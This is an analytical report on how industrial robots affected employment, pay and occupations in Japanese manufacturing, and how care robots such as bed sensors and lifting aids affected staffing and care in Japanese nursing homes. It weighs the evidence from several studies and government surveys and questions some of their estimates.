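### Higher hourly pay and shorter hours

Adachi and colleagues also estimated how robots affected pay and working hours in each commuting zone. The table shows the percentage change for one more robot per thousand workers. An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

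| Workers | Employment | Hours per worker | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +1.9 | −1.9 | +4.0 |
| High-school graduates | +2.5 | −2.0 | +3.4 |
| University graduates | +2.6* | −1.1* | +4.3 |
| Women | +1.8* | −1.4* | +4.3 |
| Aged 35 or under | +2.2* | −2.1 | +5.0 |
| Aged 50 or over | +0.5* | −0.8* | +4.6 |

Hourly pay rose for every group, somewhat more for university graduates than for high-school graduates. Weekly pay rose less, about 2 percent on average, because people worked fewer hours.

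The number of workers rose and hours per worker fell by almost the same proportion, so total hours worked hardly changed. Adachi and colleagues describe this as work-sharing. This matters for a country short of workers, because the estimated 2 percent gain in employment added almost no labour.

It is hard to believe that robots alone raised pay by as much as estimated. The average worker in the survey earned 3.17 million yen in 2007. A 2 percent rise for a thousand workers would total more than 60 million yen a year, while the average robot cost about 5.4 million yen, or perhaps three times that with installation. Places that acquired robots probably also benefited from other investment or growing industries in ways the controls did not fully remove. The survey also recorded earnings and hours only in broad ranges, which makes hourly pay hard to calculate accurately.

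### Weak points in the positive result

The industry result holds under several checks. A surge in an industry's demand could affect the price of the robots it buys, so the researchers recalculated prices using only sales to other industries, and then using only exports. A 1 percent fall in price raised employment by 0.53 percent with the first measure and 0.41 percent with the second. The effect was larger, at 0.83 percent, when they excluded the two biggest buyers, electrical machinery and transport equipment, which account for about two thirds of spending on robots.

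The result depends much more on which years the data include. The table shows the employment effect of a 1 percent fall in robot prices. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| Years included | Rise in employment (%) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1978–2017 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| 1983–2017 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 1988–2017 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 1978–2012 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
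| 1978–2007 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| 1983–2012 | 0.00 | 0.23 |

Without the last five years, the estimated gain is at most half as large and is never statistically significant. Kikuchi and colleagues also report a problem with the data for one of those years, 2017. Some figures on investment in other technology were missing, and the researchers filled the gaps with a value that becomes zero in the regression. They warn that this could bias the comparison between industries. The filled-in values are unlikely to explain the whole result, because controlling only for workers' characteristics gives a similar gain of 0.47 percent over the full period. Adachi and colleagues conclude that only a long run of data gives a stable estimate.

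Average robot prices also don't account for changes in quality. If a new robot works twice as fast as the old one and sells for the same price, the cost of robot work has halved but the recorded price hasn't changed. When Adachi and colleagues adjusted prices for estimated quality, a 1 percent fall raised employment by only 0.02 to 0.04 percent. The total effect over 40 years isn't necessarily smaller by as much, because the adjusted price probably fell much further. But the original 0.44 percent is not a reliable basis for forecasting what happens when the same amount of robot work becomes 1 percent cheaper.

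Thirteen industries is also a very small sample, and one of the 13 combines everything outside manufacturing. Differences in the use of welding robots account for about 40 percent of the weight in the estimate, so if industries that relied on welding robots grew for an unrelated reason, the method could wrongly attribute the new jobs to robots. The researchers found that early robot use did not predict employment growth between 1979 and 1982, but a test on 13 industries over three years could easily miss a real difference.

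### Fewer routine jobs in factories

Kikuchi and colleagues used the same robot records to study what kind of work people did. They compared 203 commuting zones over two periods, 1982–1997 and 1997–2012, and included only full-time workers outside farming when studying occupations. To separate automation from growth in output, they subtracted the robots each industry would have added if its robot stock had grown as fast as its output. If output grew by 20 percent and the number of robots by 50 percent, only the extra 30 percentage points counted.

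They found no clear effect on the share of people aged 25 to 64 with a job. They estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowers that share by 0.1 percentage points, but the wider of their two confidence intervals runs from a fall of 0.6 points to a rise of 0.4, so a modest loss of employment is possible.

The change in occupations is much clearer. The share of workers in routine jobs, such as operating machines, fell by 1.7 percentage points, while the share in professional, managerial, clerical and sales jobs rose by 1.3 points. Most of the growth in non-routine work was in services, although the number of factories also rose by about 8 percent. The share of workers in non-regular jobs did not increase.

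Younger workers and those without a university degree made most of this shift. The share of people in routine jobs fell by 2.2 percentage points among those aged 25 to 44, and by an estimated 0.8 points among those aged 45 to 64, though the second figure is less certain. This is what one would expect if firms laid off few existing workers and instead hired fewer young people for the factory floor.

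Kikuchi and colleagues regard their results as support for Adachi and colleagues, but the two studies' findings on factory work differ. Adachi and colleagues find that manufacturing employment rises faster than total employment, while Kikuchi and colleagues find that routine factory jobs lose 0.9 points of total employment and other factory jobs gain only about 0.3. The difference may arise because Kikuchi and colleagues exclude part-time workers and the years after 2012. Their correction for output growth doesn't seem to explain it, since they report similar results without it.

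Data on individual firms show less favourable effects from robots. *Robotics Technology and Firm-level Employment Adjustment in Japan* (Ni and Obashi, 2020) uses an annual government survey to study manufacturers with at least 50 workers from 1996 to 2017. The survey records how many people work in each division, such as production, research or sales. If a firm adds 10 people in research and cuts 15 in production, the paper counts 10 jobs created and 15 destroyed, whereas total employment would show only a loss of 5.

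In Ni and Obashi's simple regressions, firms created and destroyed more jobs when their industry bought more robots. They then used robot deliveries in the United States and North America as instrumental variables, to separate purchases driven by technology from those driven by Japanese demand. Only the effect on job destruction remained. Doubling an industry's robot deliveries reduced a firm's yearly employment growth by about 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points. The journal version, *Robotics technology and firm-level employment adjustment in Japan* (2021), also finds a negative net effect on employment.

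The robot data cover whole industries, including firms that lose sales to rivals with robots, so this result does not show what happens inside a firm that buys a robot. The instruments are also imperfect, since a worldwide boom or slump in car sales would affect both American robot purchases and Japanese employment. The study also leaves out jobs created in other industries when manufactured goods become cheaper.

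*Robots and industrial labor* (Dekle, 2020) uses Japanese industry data from 1979 to 2012 to separate three effects of robots on employment, which are displacement, the scale effect within each industry, and the extra demand across the economy when productivity rises. The economy-wide effect accounted for most of the gain in employment and was strongly positive in every estimate. The gain within each industry was significant only in some estimates, and displacement was statistically insignificant.

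In a post for the blog Econbrowser, Dekle calculates that a 15-fold rise in robots per worker increased total employment by about half a percent and employment of high-school graduates by 1.5 percent. The industry estimate by Adachi and colleagues, that 1 percent more robots meant 0.28 percent more jobs, would imply that the same rise more than doubled employment. Their estimate therefore cannot hold for Japan as a whole, though it may describe how industries grew relative to one another.

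Dekle's economy-wide effect is also the hardest of the three to measure, because many things besides robots raise national output. One of Dekle's instruments combines the growth of the older population with each industry's reliance on middle-aged workers. Ageing could affect employment in an industry directly, by making workers scarcer, as well as through robots.

### Why Japan may differ from the United States

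The findings for Germany fall between those for the two countries. Kikuchi and colleagues cite research by Dauth and colleagues, who found that robots displaced German factory workers but that new service jobs made up for the losses. Many workers stayed with their employers and moved to different tasks, according to Ni and Obashi's summary of the same research.

Job security may have made a similar adjustment easier in Japan. Large Japanese manufacturers traditionally offered long-term employment, based pay partly on seniority and negotiated with unions that represented the whole company instead of one trade. A welder could therefore move to another job in the firm without losing status or union membership. Kawasaki's company history describes an early line of robots that did the work of 20 welders over two shifts and freed them from hard, dirty and dangerous work. Adachi and colleagues interviewed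 managers at three robot makers, who all attributed Japan's early adoption of robots to these employment practices.

Robot makers stand to gain from this account, but it fits the finding that routine work declined mainly among younger people. It explains why robots met little resistance and few people lost their jobs, but not why employment would grow, since that requires firms to sell more.

In their later draft, the researchers found that a 1 percent fall in robot prices increased the value of sales within Japan by 0.83 percent but had no clear effect on exports. The draft therefore argues that other countries could achieve the same result through their own domestic markets. The researchers' 2021 column had suggested that the added sales came from exports, since Japan's car and electronics industries sell much of their output abroad.

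Japan's robot industry is not a convincing explanation either. Domestic makers supplied about 98 to 99 percent of the robots that Japan bought between 1996 and 2017, but they employed very few people, and leaving out their workers does not change the estimates. American robot makers were ahead in the early 1970s, so Japan did not start with better technology.

Kawaguchi, in *Robots increase employment*, emphasises the growth of the 1980s, when car and electronics makers were expanding but were short of workers. On this account, robots let firms produce more without taking work from anyone. This fits Deng and colleagues' evidence on labour shortages, and it helps explain why firms bought robots. It explains the later rise in employment less well, because gains caused by the 1980s boom should appear in data that end in 2007 or 2012, and they do not.

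Some of the gap between Japan and the United States may come from different methods. The US study identified the effect of robots from their spread in other advanced countries, while Adachi and colleagues used Japanese robot prices. No one has applied both methods to both countries, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the countries themselves.

This expansion would be harder to repeat with a shrinking population. The estimated gains came from sales within Japan, and fewer people will buy fewer cars and appliances unless each person spends more. If lower prices attract few extra sales, displacement is more likely to outweigh job creation. However, people who lose factory jobs should find others more easily when employers are short of workers. The local gains depended on towns attracting or keeping residents, which will be harder as more towns compete for a falling population.

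## What did robots change in Japanese nursing homes?

Neither of the two main studies of Japanese nursing homes finds that robots reduced staffing. Homes with care robots employ somewhat more people than similar homes without them, and most of the additional workers are non-regular. But the evidence that robots caused the difference is weak, and the best-known estimate, a 28 percent increase in care workers, is probably much too high.

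In Japanese factories, the estimated job gains from robots came with higher sales. A nursing home can do little to increase sales, because the government sets its prices and nearly all its beds are full. If robots add jobs in nursing homes, it is probably for some other reason.

### Comparing homes with and without robots

The 28 percent estimate comes from an August 2026 study by Eggleston and colleagues, which uses a 2017 survey of care providers. The Care Work Foundation sends this survey to a random sample each year, and about half respond. The 857 nursing homes in the study employed an average of 80 people, including 42 care workers and 8 nurses. About a quarter of the homes had a robot, most often a monitoring system such as a bed sensor. Only 7.7 percent had one for lifting or moving residents.

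Homes with robots were larger than homes without them, averaging 48 care workers against 40. They also had slightly frailer residents, owned more equipment of other kinds, and were more likely to have a personnel manager. After adjusting for these differences and for local conditions, the researchers found that homes with robots had 3 to 8 percent more staff, depending on the type of worker, though most of these staffing gaps could be due to chance.

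Homes choose whether to buy robots, so comparing homes with and without them could overstate or understate the robots' effects. The researchers address this with an instrumental variable, the number of robots each prefecture planned to subsidise in 2017 divided by its number of nursing homes. This ratio ranged from zero to 1.16 and averaged 0.21.

Suppose one prefecture planned no robots and another planned one for every two homes. The study's figures imply that the share of homes with a robot would be about 21 percentage points higher in the second prefecture, and that the average home there would have about 6 percent more care workers. If the plan affected staffing only through robots, the additional 21 homes in every 100 must account for the whole difference, so each would have about 28 percent more care workers on average (roughly 6 ÷ 0.21).

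The table compares the two methods. The reported percentages are again changes in logarithms, so the last column converts them to exact percentage changes. An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Staff | Simple comparison (%) | Subsidy method, as reported (%) | Subsidy method, exact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All care workers | +4* | +28 | +32 |
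| All nurses | +7 | +39 | +47 |
| All employees | +6* | +26 | +29 |
| Regular care workers | +3* | −8* | −8* |
| Regular nurses | +7* | 0* | 0* |
| Non-regular care workers | +8* | +106 | +189 |
| Non-regular nurses | +4* | +78 | +119 |

Eggleston and colleagues describe the number of non-regular care workers as roughly doubling, but their estimate implies that it nearly triples.

The subsidy method shows no clear effect on revenue growth, but it does suggest that robots help homes keep staff. About a third of managers said that retention was a problem, and having a robot made this answer an estimated 26 percentage points less likely, though the plausible range is wide, from about 2 to 50 points. Homes with robots were also more likely to employ foreign workers, but the subsidy method provides no evidence that robots were the reason.

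### Why the 28 percent estimate is doubtful

The subsidy method gives a far larger effect than the simple comparison. Eggleston and colleagues suggest that homes with hiring difficulties were more likely to buy robots, which would make the simple comparison understate the benefit. But this would explain the whole gap only if, without robots, those homes would have had about 20 percent fewer care workers than similar homes. The survey contains little other evidence of such severe difficulties. Homes with and without robots paid their care workers about the same and had similar turnover, although robots may already have helped by the time of the survey.

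The subsidy plans may also reflect what homes wanted. In the appendix to their May 2026 working paper, Eggleston and colleagues explain that municipalities first ask nursing homes whether they intend to buy robots, then use the answers to draw up the plans. A prefecture with many ambitious, expanding homes could therefore end up with a generous plan and more staff, even if robots had no effect. In 2016, the central government ran a separate scheme offering up to 3 million yen per home, far more than the prefectures' usual limit of 100,000 yen per robot. Homes that used one scheme may also have used the other.

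The same appendix shows how the estimates change as the researchers add controls. The table gives exact percentages, with asterisks as before.

| Controls, added in turn | All care workers | Regular care workers | Non-regular care workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −37* | −41* | −19* |
| Prefecture characteristics | −11* | −25* | +78 |
| Home's location, type and ownership | −4* | −39 | +155 |
| Residents at each level of need | +33 | −17* | +313 |
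| Equipment, management and others | +32 | −8* | +189 |

The gain in total care workers appears only after the researchers adjust for the number of residents at each level of need. The adjustment is reasonable, because homes with more residents need more staff. But it could matter this much only if homes in generous prefectures had fewer or less dependent residents than the other controls would predict, and the researchers do not explain why this would be so. The increase in non-regular workers appears as soon as they allow for differences between prefectures. The evidence is therefore stronger for a shift towards non-regular staff than for a larger workforce.

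The study also records only whether a home has any robots, so one bed sensor counts the same as fifty. If subsidies also led homes that already had robots to buy more, the method wrongly attributes any effect of those purchases to the homes that bought their first. Homes may also not use the robots they own. *Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver*, a case study of a nursing home, cites a report that about half of the facilities with such equipment do not seem to use it effectively.

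The method can give badly wrong results, as the separate estimates for each type of robot show. Taken literally, they imply that a mobility robot, which helps residents walk, wash or use the toilet, multiplies the number of non-regular care workers in a home by more than 200. This is because few homes had such robots, and the method attributes to them the effect of every robot that the subsidies encouraged.

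The cost of the extra staff is another reason for doubt. A gain of 32 percent would give the average home about 13 more care workers. If each worked 20 hours a week at the 2017 average of 965 yen an hour, they would cost about 13 million yen a year. Revenue did not clearly rise, and a subsidy of 100,000 yen would pay one of them for about five weeks. The home could afford the new workers if they mostly replaced hours that other staff had worked. The survey did not record hours, and Eggleston and colleagues accept that staffing in full-time equivalents may not have changed.

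The result is supported by similar estimates when the researchers use the 2016 subsidy plans instead, or when they allow for the other services a home provides. Prefectures with and without subsidies were also similar, but this is weaker support because a comparison of only 47 prefectures could miss an important difference. The researchers could not repeat the study for 2016 or 2018, because too few prefectures offered subsidies in 2016 and most did by 2018. They also could not check whether staffing rose after a home bought its first robot, because the survey does not identify the same home from one year to the next.

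### How the findings changed between versions

The researchers initially reported much smaller effects from the same 2017 data. *The Impact of Robots on Staffing in Nursing Homes* (2020), a summary by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI of a talk Eggleston and Lee gave there, reports that robots had little effect on overall staffing or wages. It also reports more work for non-regular nurses and higher turnover among regular care workers.

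| Version | Effect on staffing | Effect on nurses' monthly pay | Effect on care workers' turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk, May 2020 | Little overall | Little effect on wages in general | Higher among regular workers |
| Draft, January 2021 | 28% more care workers, 39% more nurses | Lower | Not significant |
| Working paper, May 2026 | Same as 2021 | Lower, in the appendix only | Not significant |
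| Article, August 2026 | Same as 2021 | Not reported | Not significant |

The later papers do not explain why the staffing result changed. Different controls could account for it, though this is only a guess based on the estimated effect on total care workers, which is close to zero without the adjustment for residents.

In a 2021 draft, Eggleston and colleagues estimated that robots reduced the monthly pay of regular nurses by about 22 percent, or 20 percent when converted exactly from logarithms. At average pay, this is a loss of about 70,000 yen a month. The researchers suggested that monitoring systems had reduced night work, or that more nurses had moved to part-time hours. Either change could suit some nurses, but without data on hours the study cannot show whether they worked less or earned less for the same work. The simple comparison shows almost no difference in nurses' pay, so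 this result depends on the subsidy method as much as the job gains do. The published article omits the pay result, which makes the findings look more favourable to workers than the full set of estimates does.

The draft also found that wages fell by 7.7 percentage points as a share of revenue, which is hard to reconcile with a large increase in staff. If a home employs 29 percent more people on the same revenue, average pay per person must fall by more than a fifth just to keep the wage share constant. Many of the new workers were probably part-time, but the number of regular staff did not clearly fall. Most likely, headcount rose much more than total hours, if it rose at all.

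The researchers observed each nursing home only once, so they had no staffing trends to compare. Stanford University's publicity piece, *How robots are easing Japan's elder care worker shortage*, overstates the evidence when it says that they compared trends and could confidently isolate the effect of robots. The research article is new, but its staffing estimates have not changed since 2021 and are for the robots in use in 2017.

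### Following homes from 2020 to 2022

The second study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024), later published in *Labour Economics* in 2025, avoids some of these problems. Three of the four researchers from the first study ran their own surveys in early 2020 and 2022. They recorded how many robots of each type a home had and, in 2022, how much it used them for particular tasks.

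A 10 percent increase in the number of robots was associated with increases of 0.24 percent in total employment and about 0.3 percent in care staff, according to the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute, a US think tank. The association was strongest for monitoring robots. The average home had 7.7 of them in 2020, and doubling that number was associated with 3 percent more care staff, or about 1.2 additional care workers or nurses. As in the first study, the increase was largest among non-regular workers.

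These gains are far smaller than the 28 percent in the first study. Buying a first robot differs from doubling the number of robots, so the estimates need not match. But the smaller estimate is more plausible, because most of the robots in both studies were monitoring systems, and it is hard to see why the first few would bring in 13 care workers if another eight bring in about one. The smaller estimate is also less than a tenth of the factory estimate by Adachi and colleagues, in which 10 percent more robots raised an industry's employment by 2.8 percent.

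Lee and colleagues also studied what share of three tasks robots did: communicating with residents, helping them move about, and transferring them, for example from bed to wheelchair. Robots' share of each task rose as homes acquired the matching type of robot. Robots therefore displaced workers from part of these tasks, but homes where robots did more of them also employed more care workers, especially non-regular ones. The researchers conclude that staff moved to "human touch" tasks, meaning personal care that robots do poorly.

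The case study of robotic care equipment reports a similar change on a much smaller scale. Earlier work by the same researchers found that care workers spoke to residents more often after long-term use of transfer equipment, and that workers and residents both smiled more.

Residents in homes with more robots had fewer pressure ulcers, and staff restrained them less often. Both associations were strongest for monitoring robots. Staff may use fewer restraints because the sensors alert them when a resident who might fall is getting up. Mobility robots, however, were associated with more falls. The Cato Institute summary suggests that frail residents may get into difficulty when they use new equipment to move about more. Residents who walk more have more chances to fall, so a higher number of falls does not prove that the robots made each walk more dangerous. Homes should still count falls as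 well as restraints when they evaluate a robot.

All these findings are associations. Following the same homes over time helps to separate the effect of robots from lasting differences between homes, such as location, but not from other changes that happen at the same time. If a home opens a new wing, buys 20 sensors and hires five care workers, the sensors will appear to have created five jobs. Homes with more monitoring and transfer robots also had more residents, higher revenue and longer waiting lists. Robots may have made these homes more attractive, or growing homes may have had more money for robots. The pandemic also fell between the two surveys, and its effects on staffing and care are difficult to separate from those of robots. Lee and colleagues had nothing like the subsidy plans to help them separate cause from effect, and their sample was less representative of the country than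 the 2017 survey's.

### How robots could add care jobs

Homes can use robots to cover unfilled posts without dismissing anyone, but this alone would not raise employment. Employment would rise if robots made it easier to recruit or keep staff. The average home in the 2017 survey lost about 15 percent of its care workers a year, or six out of 42. If it kept hiring the same number of people each year, a fall in annual departures from 15.2 to 14.8 percent would eventually leave it with 3 percent more care workers. Better retention could therefore easily explain the employment gain in the second study, which found that fewer staff left as homes acquired robots.

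Retention cannot explain the 28 percent gain in the first study. The study found that robots reduced the departure rate by about 4 percentage points, but this estimate is not statistically significant. Even if it were correct, the average home would keep fewer than two additional workers a year. Prefectures began offering subsidies only in 2015, so by 2017 retention would account for only about four of the 13 additional care workers.

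Robots could also open the work to people who cannot lift heavy residents or do many night rounds, including some older and part-time workers. Eggleston and colleagues surveyed more than 700 managers in January 2020. About 86 percent agreed that wearable lifting aids reduce physical strain, and 72 percent agreed that monitoring robots relieve mental stress. Workers were less enthusiastic in a government survey that the researchers cite. Among those who had used monitoring robots, 42 percent said the robots reduced psychological burden, and 32 percent reported visiting residents' rooms less often.

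Because prices are fixed, nursing homes compete on location, convenience and quality of care, which gives them a reason to spend any savings from robots on staff. The homes in the study are also all non-profit by law, so they have no shareholders to receive the savings. Spending the savings on staff could raise staffing even in a home with no empty beds, but only to the extent that the robots save money.

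The law requires one care worker or nurse for every three residents, but the main type of home has about one for every 1.2. Most homes were free to reduce staff and apparently chose not to. If they had already been at the minimum, a study could have found no job losses simply because the law prevented them. The true margin above the minimum is smaller than these figures suggest, because the survey counts part-time workers the same as full-time workers and includes some staff who work in day care or visit clients at home.

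Some of the additional work may come from the robots themselves, because staff have to deal with faults, maintain the equipment and help residents use it. In a government trial in 40 homes, care workers said that lifting machines took time to use, but they also reported greater safety and better communication with residents. Jobs created this way add to the cost of using robots and do not necessarily give residents more care.

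### If a robot could work a whole shift

The robots in both studies do a small part of a care worker's job. A bed sensor detects that a resident is getting up, but a person still has to go to the room, steady the resident and help them use the toilet. When a machine speeds up one task and people must do the rest, their work can become more valuable. A robot that could do every task on a shift would leave no work for a person, so the staffing increase in these studies could turn into a reduction.

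The first such robots might still displace few people. A home with 42 care workers and three vacancies could use robots to fill them. After that, each additional robot would compete with someone the home employs or would otherwise hire. Non-regular workers, who account for the gains in both studies, could be the first to lose work because their contracts are easier to end.

Current staffing rules would allow homes to cut many staff. The average home of the main type has 62 residents and about 49 care workers and nurses, while the law requires only 21. Even allowing for part-time staff and other services, a home could probably remove many posts before reaching the minimum. Few homes have done so with sensors and lifting aids, but that is weak evidence of what they would do with a machine that could replace a person. The trial in 40 homes gives a small sign of how displacement might begin.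 Managers reported that, with monitoring robots, one worker could sometimes give help that used to need several, although the help took as long as before.

The findings on residents are equally hard to extend, because they come from homes where people remained responsible for care and could step in when a machine failed. Fewer pressure ulcers in a home with bed sensors do not show that a robot could safely turn a frail resident at night with nobody else in the room.

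## Why do care robots spread slowly?

Care robots have spread slowly in Japan because most save little staff time, and care homes earn no more for safer care or lighter work for staff. Bed sensors are the main exception. Almost half of residential care services now have monitoring systems, while machines that lift or move people remain uncommon after more than ten years of state support.

### What care providers have bought since 2013

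In April 2013 the health and industry ministries began choosing care tasks, such as lifting residents and communicating with them, for which they would subsidise robot development. Subsidies for buyers followed in 2015, and 43 of the 47 prefectures had introduced them by 2019, according to Eggleston and colleagues. In their survey data, the share of nursing homes with any robot rose from 17.6 percent in 2016 to 26 percent in 2017. That year 5.3 percent of homes had mobility robots, most of which were bathing aids, and only 0.8 percent had a robot that helped residents move about indoors.

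Nursing homes were ahead of other care providers in adopting robots. The anthropologist James Wright cites a 2019 survey of more than 9,000 care providers of all kinds, in which about 10 percent had introduced a robot.

The latest national figures come from the health ministry's *Survey on Improving Productivity in Care Workplaces* (2026), which 6,875 providers answered between September and November 2025. The table compares them with the 2017 figures.

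| Device | Nursing homes, 2017 (%) | Residential and overnight care, 2025 (%) | Day care, 2025 (%) | Home visits, 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 14.9 | 47.2 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Transfer | 7.7 | 15.8 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Mobility, excluding bathing and toileting | about 1 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Toileting | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Bathing | 2.9 | 26.2 | 14.7 | 2.2 |
| Communication | 2.8 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

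The use of monitoring equipment has clearly spread. It rose by 17 points in three years, from 30.0 percent of residential and overnight services in fiscal 2022, according to the ministry's summary of the survey. The other increases since 2017 are hard to interpret, because the 2025 survey covers more kinds of residential care and counts simpler equipment. Of the 903 providers with transfer aids, 61 percent had a sling hoist, which lifts a person in a fabric seat hung from a frame. Assist suits, which support a worker's back, were also common, but most had no motor, and only 45 of the 903 providers had a powered one. At least 18 percent of providers with bathing equipment first bought some before 2011, before the robot programme began.

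Ownership figures also overstate how many providers use care robots. Among providers that had bought transfer aids, 19 percent no longer used them. The share was the same for communication robots but 2 percent for monitoring systems. The most common reason for giving up transfer, toileting and communication devices was that they had not brought the expected benefit.

Care in people's own homes has hardly changed. When the ministry asked home-visit providers what made technology hard to use there, 60 percent said clients had no suitable internet connection, 42 percent said the home was unsuitable, and 36 percent said staff could not easily bring the equipment. A hoist in a private home also serves only one person and goes unused between visits, while one in a nursing home can serve several residents a day.

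### What a home gains from a robot

A care home earns nothing extra when a machine makes lifting residents safer or more comfortable, because prices are fixed and most homes are nearly full. In the ministry's survey, only 7 percent of providers with monitoring systems said the systems had improved their finances.

Fixed prices hold back robots that improve care or reduce strain on workers' backs, but they would not hold back a robot that clearly saved labour. If a robot lets a home give the same care with fewer paid hours, the home keeps the whole saving, at least until the government next revises its prices. A factory might have to pass part of the saving on to customers.

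Low pay reduces the value of any labour saved. The average transfer aid in the ministry's survey cost 570,000 yen. If it lasts five years and an hour of a care worker's time costs the home 1,500 yen, the aid pays for itself by saving about 12 minutes a day. In a factory where an hour of work costs 3,000 yen, 6 minutes would be enough. The home must also be able to use the time, and 12 minutes saved one minute at a time will not shorten anyone's shift.

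This obstacle is shrinking. In *Survey on Securing Staff at Special Nursing Homes*, Mizokawa (2026) reports that 91 percent of homes had raised pay because the minimum wage rose. The survey, by a public agency that lends to care providers, also found that 64 percent of homes were short of staff, by 5.5 workers on average. A home that cannot fill a post may value an extra hour of work at much more than the wage. But it can recruit abroad, and 65 percent of the homes employed foreign workers.

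Small nursing homes find it harder to adopt robots than large ones because they must spread the cost of a wireless network and staff training over fewer residents. Eggleston and colleagues estimate that in 2017, a nursing home with twice as many residents as another was about 7 percentage points more likely to have a robot. A modest gap remained in 2025, when 91 percent of ordinary special nursing homes (the main type) and 81 percent of the small local ones used at least one technology on the ministry's list, which includes software and staff headsets.

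### Subsidies and fee supplements favour sensors

Purchase subsidies are now much more generous than the usual 2017 limit of 100,000 yen per robot. Under its fiscal 2025 rules, Chiba Prefecture pays three quarters of the cost, up to 1 million yen for each transfer or bathing aid and 300,000 yen for most other devices. A care home that bought the average transfer aid would pay about 140,000 yen itself. On the assumptions above, it would recover this by saving 3 minutes a day.

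Price alone does not seem to explain why transfer aids are uncommon. Providers with no technology at all cite cost most often, with 68 percent naming the purchase price and 49 percent the running costs, which purchase subsidies do not cover. Yet two thirds of these providers had never applied for a subsidy. Of those, 49 percent said there was no device they wanted to buy, while only 11 percent said the subsidy was too small. Many providers that cite cost probably mean that the devices do too little for the money.

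In 2024 the government also began paying homes for using technology. To receive the lower rate of its productivity supplement, about 100 yen per resident a month, a home needs at least one suitable device. The upper rate is about 1,000 yen. It requires a home to report results and to have monitoring for every resident, headsets or similar devices for all staff on duty, and software for care records, none of which lifts or moves anyone.

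The effect on a home's decision can be large. The table shows a rough calculation for a home with 62 residents, the 2017 average for the main type of home. It assumes that sensors cost 150,000 yen, the 2025 median price, and last five years, and that staff time costs 1,500 yen an hour. It excludes running costs and the other equipment that the upper rate requires.

| Support for the home | Yearly cost of sensors after support (yen) | Staff time the home must save each night to break even |
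|---|---|---|
| None | 1,860,000 | 3.4 hours |
| Upper supplement only | 1,116,000 | 2 hours |
| Subsidy of three quarters only | 465,000 | 51 minutes |
| Both | The home gains 279,000 | None |

Without support, sensors for every bed would pay for themselves only if they saved almost half of one worker's eight-hour night shift, but with both kinds of support they could do so without saving any time. The rapid spread of monitoring is therefore weaker evidence of its usefulness than it seems. In the ministry's survey, 40 percent of owners said a subsidy had helped prompt the purchase, while 34 percent mentioned a proposal from care workers.

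In August 2025, 32 percent of special nursing homes received the lower rate of the supplement and only 2.8 percent received the upper rate. Among all providers on the lower rate, 62 percent said they could not easily install monitoring for every resident, and 38 percent said the upper rate involved too much work for the money. Monitoring began to spread well before the supplement existed, so the payment explains only part of its growth.

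### Do staffing rules hold robots back?

Most care homes employ far more staff than the legal minimum of one care worker or nurse for every three residents, so the rule rarely stops them from replacing a worker with a machine.

Since 2024, Japan has allowed some residential homes that use several technologies to employ as few as 0.9 workers for every three residents, instead of one. The change applies to what the law calls specified facilities, which include many privately run homes but not special nursing homes. A home with 60 residents could reduce its minimum from 20 workers to 18. By mid-January 2026, only 27 of about 6,000 homes had registered. When the ministry asked others why they had not, 39 percent said that using several technologies was difficult, and 38 percent said they were not considering staffing at the lower level.

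The staffing minimum is more likely to matter at night, when few people are on duty. If sensors cut the work of two night workers by an eighth, they save only a quarter of one worker's time, so the home still needs both. Separate rules allow some homes with monitoring to have fewer night staff, but only 3 percent of providers with monitoring systems said they had reduced the number on duty.

### What three robots did to staff time

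Wright's *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023) gives the most detailed account of why staff stop using robots. In the Association for Anthropology, Gerontology and the Life Course's *Relatives and Robots*, Wright describes spending seven months in a care home before, during and after trials of Hug, a lifting robot; Paro, a robot seal meant to comfort people with dementia; and Pepper, a small humanoid.

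In this home, 86 percent of the staff complained of back pain, and workers had to lift each resident who could not stand about eight times a day. But they stopped using Hug, the lifting robot, within days. They had to wheel it from room to room, which took time they would otherwise have spent with residents, and it could lift only a few residents comfortably.

Paro was more popular, but staff had to watch how residents used it. One resident tried to remove its fur, and another became so attached to it that she refused to eat or go to bed without it. The exercise sessions Pepper led still needed a care worker, because residents joined in only when one stood beside the robot, copied its movements and repeated its instructions. Pepper's small repertoire also began to bore people after a few weeks.

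All three robots created work for staff, who had to move, clean and start them, explain them to residents and put them away, as Wright says in a passage quoted in Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?*. The director of the home concluded that none of the robots had saved enough labour.

A machine can make a lift easier and still take more staff time. In an invented example, two workers lift a resident by hand in 2 minutes, which uses 4 minutes of staff time. With a machine, one worker can do it alone, but needs 1 minute to fetch it, 2 minutes to fit the sling, 2 minutes to lift the resident and 1 minute to return it. That adds 2 minutes of staff time per lift, or 16 minutes a day for a resident who needs eight lifts. Keeping the machine in the room removes the extra time, but the home then needs many more machines.

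Wright studied one home and three now-old products, which the director judged mainly by staff time. Residents who enjoyed Paro may have benefited in ways this measure missed. However, the ministry's national survey shows a similar pattern for transfer aids, the equipment used to lift people. Of the providers that had these aids, 84 percent said they had reduced the strain on staff, but only 39 percent said they had made work more efficient. Among 126 providers that answered more detailed questions about transfer and mobility aids, 38 percent found storage, preparation and upkeep burdensome, and 32 percent said fitting the device took too long.

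### Less strain and fewer night rounds

Many providers value lifting equipment even if it does not make work faster. Of the 126 providers that gave detailed answers in the ministry's survey, 94 percent said that transfer and mobility aids had reduced physical strain, and 80 percent said that one worker could now help a resident alone. Most of these answers probably came from managers, who had often proposed the purchase. The answers also exclude providers that had stopped using the devices.

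Reducing strain on staff can be worth money even if each lift takes longer. A health ministry survey cited by Eggleston and colleagues found that 14 percent of people who left care jobs named back pain as a reason. Keeping one such worker would save a home the cost of finding a replacement, but this saving comes late and is hard to attribute to a machine. Only 45 percent of the 126 providers said the aids had helped to prevent resignations.

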